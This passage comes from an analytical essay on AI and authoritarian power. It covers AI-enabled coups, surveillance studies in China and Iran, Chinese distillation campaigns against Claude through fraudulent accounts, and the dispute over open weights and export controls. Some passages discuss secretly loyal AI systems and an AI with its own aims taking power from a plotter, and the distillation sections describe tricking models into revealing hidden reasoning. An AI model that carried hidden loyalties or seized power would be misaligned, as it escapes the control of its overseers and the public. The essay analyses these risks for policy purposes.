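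Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of their safeguards on the way to a coup. But they argue that he would need help to remove some of them, and that he might never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of the authors' work, argues that a plotter who replaces people with AI must trust the AI completely, because he has no people left to control it with. That makes it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power for itself. The authors accept that a coup could end this way. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it doesn't protect the state if he goes ahead.

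A coup in one country would not be permanent by itself either, since other states could still bring the new ruler down. According to the paper, non-interference treaties could remove this check if the parties made them impossible to undo. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal that included a promise of non-interference.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei brought the argument to a much larger audience in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He was writing about what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, he thought such AI might be one or two years away.

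He named four ways a government could use it for repression, and each would replace people on whom rulers now depend:

- Swarms of armed drones could do the work of soldiers. With millions or billions of them, a government could defeat other armies and also follow every citizen around.
- AI that reads and understands all electronic communication could do the work of informers. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so outright.
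- Propaganda from an AI companion that has known someone for years could produce the loyalty that rulers now buy or frighten out of people.
- A "virtual Bismarck" could replace the clever ministers whom dictators are afraid to appoint.

Amodei's evidence is stronger for drones and surveillance than for propaganda. Drones already dominate the fighting in Ukraine, though mostly under human control, and surveillance of this sort mainly requires enough compute. His evidence for propaganda is that some people fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. This shows that a model can strongly influence some users, but not that it could brainwash most of a population.

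He ranked the possible culprits by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centers, and finally AI companies, including his own. He put companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. According to Davidson and colleagues, a company could get around this obstacle if its secretly loyal systems were already running in the army, because it would not have to build an army of its own. They think the heads of AI projects are the most likely people to try this.

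Amodei would completely prohibit democracies from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He argued that existing law may not be enough. An American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution, though until now nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe and connect them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He suggested new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI also help a country defend itself, so for these he asked for caution and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Anthropic and the American government later had a contract dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and weapons.

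Critics doubted Amodei's motives and consistency. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The Decoder added that Anthropic supplies its models to the US government through Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use to track down migrants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs critique of the essay, called it strange to arm the United States against a danger that Amodei admits mostly threatens the Chinese people.

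Amodei's answer to that last point was that a country with a large enough lead could conquer others. He doubted that nuclear weapons would prevent this, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. But he also considered a world in which no country can overpower another, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and each government represses its own people, whom a balance of power between states would not protect. His main remedy, denying China chips, would reduce how much surveillance the Communist Party could run. His remedies don't deal with open-weight models, which any government can download.

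### What existing systems have done

The best quantitative evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched local protests with government contracts for facial-recognition systems, and found that local governments bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems reduced protest, the economists used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather increased protest less where the police had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software afterward, for both the state and commercial customers.

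This evidence is stronger than a simple correlation because it relies on the weather, which police don't control. It shows that surveillance reduced ordinary local protest, but not that the police needed fewer officers or that the regime became safer from its own elite.

Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system, is an example of using AI to monitor the elite. It compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, Gunitsky wrote in hegemon. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Being flagged doesn't prove guilt, but the officials' resistance suggests that the system found some real corruption. It also shows that a government's ability to monitor subordinates with AI is limited while it still needs their cooperation to run the system.

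AI has hardly begun to replace people who work for the state. The head of the Russian network RT said in 2024 that some of its anchors don't exist and so would never be arrested. The figures given for government work are still ambitions. Russia's digital minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of federal operations to AI agents within two years.

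Democracies use some of the same technology. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems across ten stages, from the first idea to current oversight. The systems were license-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, the Israeli military's Lavender, a policing platform in China, and Sfera in Russia. They found the same features enabling repression in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations: agencies turned administrative records over to the police, human reviewers failed to do their checks, and the software recorded traits that identified minorities. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of regime.

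The study covers six systems, chosen from those with enough public documentation in English, so it can't show how common these features are or that the Dutch and Chinese governments do comparable harm with them. It does show that an elected government can have the equipment in place before anyone decides to abuse it.

Dictatorships also last longer than they used to. The typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then, according to research by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that Democracy Digest summarized in 2020. AI can explain little of this increase, because governments had little AI for most of the period since 2000.

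Iran has tested how far surveillance can replace force. After the protests of 2022, the government installed cameras that detect women without a hijab, but many women still went without one. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the regime survived by having men, including foreign militiamen, shoot demonstrators, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. In a later article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argued that this pattern is general, because surveillance can find an opponent, but someone who may disobey still has to arrest him.

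Today's AI systems support the part of the warning about surveillance. The claim that a ruler could rule without relying on people is still a forecast, and it depends on robots at least as much as on better AI models.

### False alarms and frightened citizens

Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and argue that AI will never make a perfect police state possible, because any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the threshold is low, the police harass innocent people and anger them, but if it is high, the police miss real opponents.

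Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system judges 99% of people correctly. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 harmless people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags would be a threat. In a country of 1.4 billion, it would raise about 14 million false alarms.

The paper's claim that no amount of computing can change this is too strong. A second test, just as accurate and independent of the first, would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and keep 98 of the threats, so about half of the remaining suspects would be real. Human analysts can't closely investigate ten thousand people in every city, but AI might, at the prices that already let a rich state afford to read a nation's messages. However, two tests are rarely independent, since both may misread the same joke. Some governments also accept false alarms, as China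 did when it detained Uyghurs in Xinjiang on a huge scale.

Their other reasons would apply even if the surveillance were accurate. Citizens who know that a program looks for certain words stop using them, and officials who want to please the country's leaders tell them what they want to hear. China's Health Code, the phone app that determined who could travel during the pandemic, lost its credibility partly because officials abused it. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Once people see a system misused or making mistakes, they may fear it less, and a police state relies heavily on fear of surveillance to keep people obedient.

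Repression may also spoil the data AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this on Chinese censorship, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). AI trained to censor became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. It did worst in crises, when people suddenly revealed what they thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Current models learn from text written all over the world, so they should recognize dissent better than a program trained only on censored posts, but they still can't learn opinions that people were too afraid to write down.

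In 2022, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI can also undermine autocracies by reinforcing a regime's own fantasies, as MediaPost's *The decline of western civilization optimized* reported. A dictator misled by flattering AI may lose power sooner, but he may also start a war that a better-informed one would have avoided. Farrell, Newman and Wallace called such dictators more dangerous.

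### Engineers as the new palace guard

In October 2026 Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier published *The AI Autocrat*, the most direct challenge to the idea that AI can free a ruler from his helpers. They argue that such a ruler would come to depend on the engineers who build, repair and retrain his systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne.

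The engineers would decide which threats the ruler sees, and he couldn't check their work. During a rebellion they could delay a warning by a few hours and wait to see who won. Russia already gives such people special treatment. When IT workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and it exempted them from the mobilization that autumn.

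The ruler may still be better off. He can pay and watch a few hundred engineers far more easily than a million police officers, and engineers have no troops. But a few hundred people can also organize a conspiracy more easily than a million can, and if the police are robots, the engineers may control them.

The stronger reply is that AI may replace the engineers too. Gunitsky reports meeting a prominent researcher who expected AI systems to run themselves soon, and Davidson and colleagues assume something similar. Much of the engineers' work is of a kind that AI already does in the leading labs. A ruler who got rid of them would depend on a system that nobody around him understood, and he would have no one left to find any secret loyalty that someone had built into it.

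Most autocracies can't build such systems and would have to rent them. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will manage the planned data center in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky compares this arrangement to Byzantine emperors hiring foreign guards because the guards had no relatives in rival factions. But Washington can cut off access, as it showed with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A regime can avoid this risk by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips, where no foreign government can turn it off.

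## 2025 to 2026: Chinese models, charges of copying and the dispute over open weights

By 2026 a government looking for a strong model to download would probably have chosen a Chinese one. R1, which the start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model to alarm Washington. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), R1 appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train, a small fraction of what American labs were spending.

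In 2024 Aschenbrenner had expected China to need American secrets, but DeepSeek had apparently built R1 without them, and it released the model for free. But David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", Newsday reported. Suspicion had begun before R1 came out. In 2024 security researchers at Microsoft had seen people with apparent ties to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI through its API, which lets other companies' software send questions to its models.

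In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. Amodei later quoted the line on Anthropic's website. The word "stolen" could cover a spy who copies a file of weights, an engineer who takes design documents, or a company that asks a model millions of questions, and each of these calls for a quite different defense.

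That July the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that backed American open-weight models. For the sake of influence, the administration wanted any free models that businesses and universities around the world built on to be American. Within six months of R1, the government was encouraging companies to release models for free while its officials accused China of taking them. The two positions are compatible if companies withhold their best models, but together they made it harder to say exactly what China had done wrong.

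### From stolen weights to copied answers

By early 2026, the charge against China had moved from stealing weights to distillation. One reason is probably that a lab can look for signs of distillation by searching its records for millions of suspicious questions, whereas it may never notice the theft of its weights.

Three companies made the charge of copying in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026), and urged lawmakers not to let China advance "autocratic AI" with repackaged American work. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000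 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each one request and its answer) with its Claude models.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of unrelated customers.

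The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described four things a developer can get this way:

- practice problems and worked examples for its own model to learn from
- the step-by-step reasoning that American labs usually hide, which a developer has to trick the model into writing out
- a cleaner set of training data, because the stronger model can find errors and junk in it
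- an examiner that marks the student's attempts, so that the student learns which strategies work

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the company that had first caused alarm, for about 150,000, or less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

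DeepSeek's small share includes the case that most resembles the fear of a dictator controlling AI. Its staff asked Claude for harmless substitutes for questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks they wanted these to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, they were using an American model to help automate censorship, and they needed only an account to do it.

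On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. He named no company, and he promised to share information with American developers. He also conceded that copies made this way lack the full abilities of the original, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then sent a cable around the world naming the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

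A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

### Twenty-six questions a day

On June 10 Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. According to Euronext (2026), operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5.

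The exchanges averaged about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts over the 44 days. A programmer using Claude can exceed that in a morning. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, an operation that divided its questions evenly would never have reached the cap. A cap of ten would have restricted these accounts, but Alibaba could have kept up the same total by opening about 65,000 accounts, while Anthropic's paying customers would have had to stop work after ten questions.

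In September Anthropic published larger figures. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in fourteen days of July to DeepSeek, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The details available for several of the campaigns are sufficient to repeat the calculation.

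| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 44 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | about 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, rerouted customers | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |

These are averages, and some accounts must have been much busier than others. A cap of 100 a day would have hindered Zhipu, and Alibaba on its busiest day, but would have had little effect on Moonshot.

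Moonshot's method was also the hardest to recognize. It passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. DeepSeek did something similar with people who used its models through outside programming tools. Because real people had written the requests for their own purposes, the traffic looked like ordinary use. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people connected with governments, and that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

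Anthropic caught Alibaba by comparing accounts. Thousands of them attached the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A developer can compare only the traffic it can see, and many customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon promises these customers that it won't share their questions or Claude's answers with Anthropic. According to CNAS, each provider sees only a fragment of a campaign spread across several providers.

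On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The published evidence fits companies copying a competitor in a fierce market at least as well as it fits a state program, though a state that wanted the resulting models could obtain them in either case.

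### What a copy contains

A developer that distills a model chooses the questions, so it can target tasks its own model does badly, such as fixing code or using software tools. It doesn't get the methods behind the stronger model, and it still has to train its own. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April that distillation cannot be used to steal a model "wholesale". She said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that it lets a developer speed up or skip certain stages, mostly by supplying training data.

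Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them match or pass it. That is plausible when a Chinese model is trained to imitate a stronger model's answers. It is less certain when the stronger model only grades the Chinese model's own answers, because a model can recognize a good solution that it would not have found, and the Chinese model can learn from that grade.

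Anthropic also warned that distilled models lose the safeguards of the original, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. A model trained on another model's answers about programming learns nothing from them about refusing. But a state can remove the refusals from any model it runs on its own machines by training it further, so the loss of safeguards matters more when criminals or terrorists download the distilled model.

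The hardest question is how much Chinese developers gain, and CNAS and Toner answered it differently. CNAS based its answer partly on the volume of material. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the research group Epoch AI put the set of examples that R1 learned to imitate at 6.4 billion. CNAS wrote that even a third of the new material would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The three companies also did not take equal shares. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set. At least on the February figures, the volume argument therefore holds for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek.

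CNAS also argued that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into copying if they gained nothing from it. This shows only that the copying is worth more than it costs. Exame gives the price of Fable, Anthropic's most expensive public model, as $50 per million tokens of output. Even at that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a large training run today at hundreds of millions. A company would pay $20 million even for a modest improvement, so the copying doesn't show that the improvement is decisive.

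CNAS acknowledged that outsiders cannot measure how much copied data improves Chinese models. They would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and they have neither the model nor the data. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming skill is easy to copy or that Chinese companies work harder on what customers pay for. CNAS nevertheless thought the government should act without waiting for complete information, because each generation of models built with copied data helps to build the next and AI is starting to speed up AI research.

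Toner accepted that the copying was real and helped Chinese companies, but she doubted that it was the main reason they stay close behind, and she warned against a policy that assumes they can't innovate. She also thought measures aimed only at distillation could easily do more harm than good, because stricter checks put off legitimate customers and staff who hunt for distillation have less time to hunt for Chinese hackers. Two weeks before her testimony, hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading American labs. Limits on Claude accounts would not have prevented that theft. She recommended steps that protect against several threats at once, such as better security, sharing of intelligence, and a statement from the Justice Department that labs may cooperate on defense without breaking antitrust law. Company lawyers had been advising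 the labs to limit such cooperation.

Given what people knew in April, Toner had the better case, because the measures she wanted would be useful no matter how much distillation matters. The delays Chinese developers ran into later in the year are evidence for CNAS's position.

Just Security proposed going further, in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so American suppliers would need a license, which the government would usually refuse. The president would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and, if they still did not stop, cut them off from the American financial system. Just Security pointed to dozens of contracts in which the People's Liberation Army bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts are much better evidence of military use than the 2024 ChatBIT paper,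 but the army could use DeepSeek's models whether or not DeepSeek had copied anyone.

The proposal is also open to a charge of hypocrisy, since American labs trained their models on text and images that other people had made, often without asking. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Fortune, 2026). This weakens the companies' moral complaint but has little effect on the security argument, which concerns what an authoritarian government could do with the copied models.

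According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department was still holding off in June 2026 to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Zhipu, which the Biden administration had added to the list in January 2025, continued to release strong models.

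### Kimi K3

On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for designing websites and other front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still felt noticeably worse to use than those two models. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research company Creative Strategies, called K3 a "good model" but thought a cheaper OpenAI model was better.

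Six days after the release, Kratsios wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

The dates make the strongest form of the charge harder to believe. Fable 5 was on sale for only a few days in June before the Commerce Department's order took it offline, and it came back on July 1. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks of access before it released K3. Developers need far longer than that to plan and complete the first and largest phase of training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so Fable can have contributed little or nothing to that phase. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the later phase, when developers refine the model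 on particular tasks, which can strongly affect its score on a coding test.

Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns models other than Fable. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic wrote that only one case of distillation had involved Fable or its close relative Mythos. According to Infobae's account of the report, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the defenses were too good, while most of the requests that Moonshot rerouted went to an older model, Opus. Kratsios may have had intelligence that Anthropic did not publish. The public evidence is strong that Moonshot copied from Claude on a large scale, but much weaker that K3 is a copy of Fable. Moonshot's statement about its architecture may also be true, since a developer can improve a model's design and still train it on the answers of another company's model.

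The White House then said that distillation was an accepted, common practice, but that it was theft when a company did it on an industrial scale through fake accounts, evasion or breach of a provider's terms, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Asked whether this was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's Brockman said it was "definitely a technical issue".

### The letter and Amodei's reply

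By late July, some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights let more people take part in the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They wanted the government to deal with distillation through narrow legal and commercial rules. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, much as Zuckerberg had written two years earlier.

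Some people accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were a public good as long as they lacked dangerous abilities. He then distinguished two fears that others in the debate had treated as one.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. That danger did not depend on whether the government published its models, still less on whether American businesses used them. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. His second fear was that criminals or terrorists would misuse a powerful model. Open weights do make this danger worse, but banning American businesses from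 using open models would not stop criminals or terrorists from using them.

Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chip-making machines from China, stop the smuggling of them, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be required to pass safety tests before release, with China taking part if possible. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access favors defenders. He wrote that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

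This is the clearest statement by any of the main participants of how little a ban on open models would do about a dictator. If the worst model is a secret one, a government can't prevent it by banning published models or by publishing its own country's, the two policies that people had drawn from the fear since 2016. But Amodei was thinking about regimes that can build frontier models, while a smaller dictatorship would download one. The tests he proposed would cover help with hacking and biological weapons and disobedience to a model's makers, but not skill at reading a nation's messages and picking out the dissidents. Such a ruler would want that ability most, and any good model has it because it is also useful for ordinary office work.

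Companies on every side of the dispute had money at stake. National Law Review reported that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. OpenRouter's customers look for a good price, so its figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. A software company that builds on a free model saves the fees it would otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from whichever model runs in their data centers, and CNAS noted that all three host models from companies accused of distillation.

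Anthropic loses a sale whenever a customer picks Kimi over Claude. It was also nearing a public share sale when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026) discussed in Fortune what the copying meant for its claim to a lasting lead. Each of Amodei's measures would help his company, since the first two would slow its Chinese rivals and the third would impose on them a cost that Anthropic already bears. He rejected the ban, which would have helped Anthropic most directly, and this is some evidence that he meant what he said, though the ban already had powerful opponents when he wrote.

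### Beijing's own controls

China's official line favors openness. Xi Jinping has called for open cooperation on AI and argued against stretching the idea of national security too far, an argument aimed at American chip controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the distillation charges as a new round of those controls and attributed them to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. Not every Chinese expert dismisses the charges. CNAS quotes another Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

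After reports that Beijing was discussing limits on the export of its own models, two Chinese ministries published a draft on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue that until then had served mainly to protect China's hold on things like rare earths and battery materials. A company would need a license to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model passed one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

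- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on some public ranking, whether for performance, usage, safety or efficiency

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, which is a fair measure of China's chip shortage. Four models, including Kimi K3, passed the second threshold. The third could cover almost any model, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

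China's commerce ministry wanted to keep AI under human control and to stop "malicious entities" from using it against infrastructure, defense industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These concerns are also familiar in Washington. The draft export controls would still allow open weights. Models already public would stay unrestricted, and new open-source releases would qualify for simpler procedures such as automatic licenses. Remote use through a website or API would need no license, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

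The comment period on the draft rules closed on November 15. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the rules were still a draft five days later, and only a temporary duty to register exports was in force, with its scope unsettled. In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption for public models gave companies a reason to publish their next models quickly.

Officials can stop granting even a license that they grant automatically. Bostrom's objection to openness that a lab can end at will applies equally when a government can end it. A country or company that relies on free Chinese models keeps the ones it has already downloaded, but it can't count on getting the next one.

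### Where things stood in December

The measure that hurt Chinese developers most in late 2026 was the Commerce Department's rule on AI chips, which took effect on November 19. It also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad instead of importing. Operators outside the United States now need a license to rent a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those that already had Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

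Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign providers. If it loses them, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter said. Moonshot had the same trouble and had begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead.

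These reports are better evidence that distillation matters than any count of exchanges, because they describe what happened when developers had less model output to copy. However, their sources are unnamed and may find it convenient to blame Washington for delays that had other causes. The reports also suggest that developers adapt by switching to less protected models. If Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models but Google and Meta do not, a Chinese company can still copy from Google and Meta. When companies defend their models individually, the copying therefore mostly moves to other companies' models.

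Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows the frequent updates between major releases, while losing overseas chips slows the large training runs behind the major releases. This supports Amodei's view in July that chips were the most direct way to keep China behind.

None of these measures stops an American business or a foreign police force from downloading Kimi K3. The administration was also inconsistent about chips. Until January 2026 it routinely refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to commercial buyers in China, but it then began to consider them case by case.

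Estimates of the gap between open Chinese models and the best closed American ones fell during the year, though different people made them by different methods. The Commerce Department's evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, and in July judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about level with an American model six months older. Mozilla and Raschka later estimated a gap of three to four months for open models in general. The choice of tests may explain part of the fall. Distillation raises scores most on tasks that resemble the questions a developer copied, and public benchmarks are full of such tasks, so a distilled model can look closer to the model it copied than it is in everyday work. All the estimates compare released models, and the American labs have stronger ones that they have not released.

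Chan expects the gap to widen again in the near term. After that, he thinks Washington will find it harder to restrict Chinese developers who have learned to train on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. GLM-5.5 would also be large enough to need an export license under Beijing's draft, so Zhipu may have to satisfy two governments before anyone abroad can download it.

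## 2024 to 2026: the American government as the feared controller

By 2026, many people who feared that a state would take control of advanced AI had their own government in mind. In February, American officials told Anthropic to lift its last two limits on military use of Claude or lose its government business. They later called the company a danger to national security and began removing Claude from military computers, while other officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying it.

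Americans had reasons to distrust their security agencies long before chatbots existed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining users' data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Officials defended the phone program as lawful under a secret court's reading of the Patriot Act of 2001, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. When OpenAI appointed a former NSA director to its board in 2024, Snowden told people never to trust the company.

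In December 2024 Andreessen said on the podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had told him that spring not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would work with two or three large companies and control them closely. He did not name the officials, and he had invested in start-ups and backed Trump in the election. The administration's published advice, however, included NTIA's July 2024 recommendation against restricting existing open models, which many start-ups build on. That recommendation doesn't disprove his account of the private conversations. The clearest case of officials trying to force an AI company to do what they wanted came later, in public, under Trump.

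### The last two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest history of the dispute, and neither side contests most of it. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had made a version called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. Agencies could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and hack foreign targets, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

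In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.

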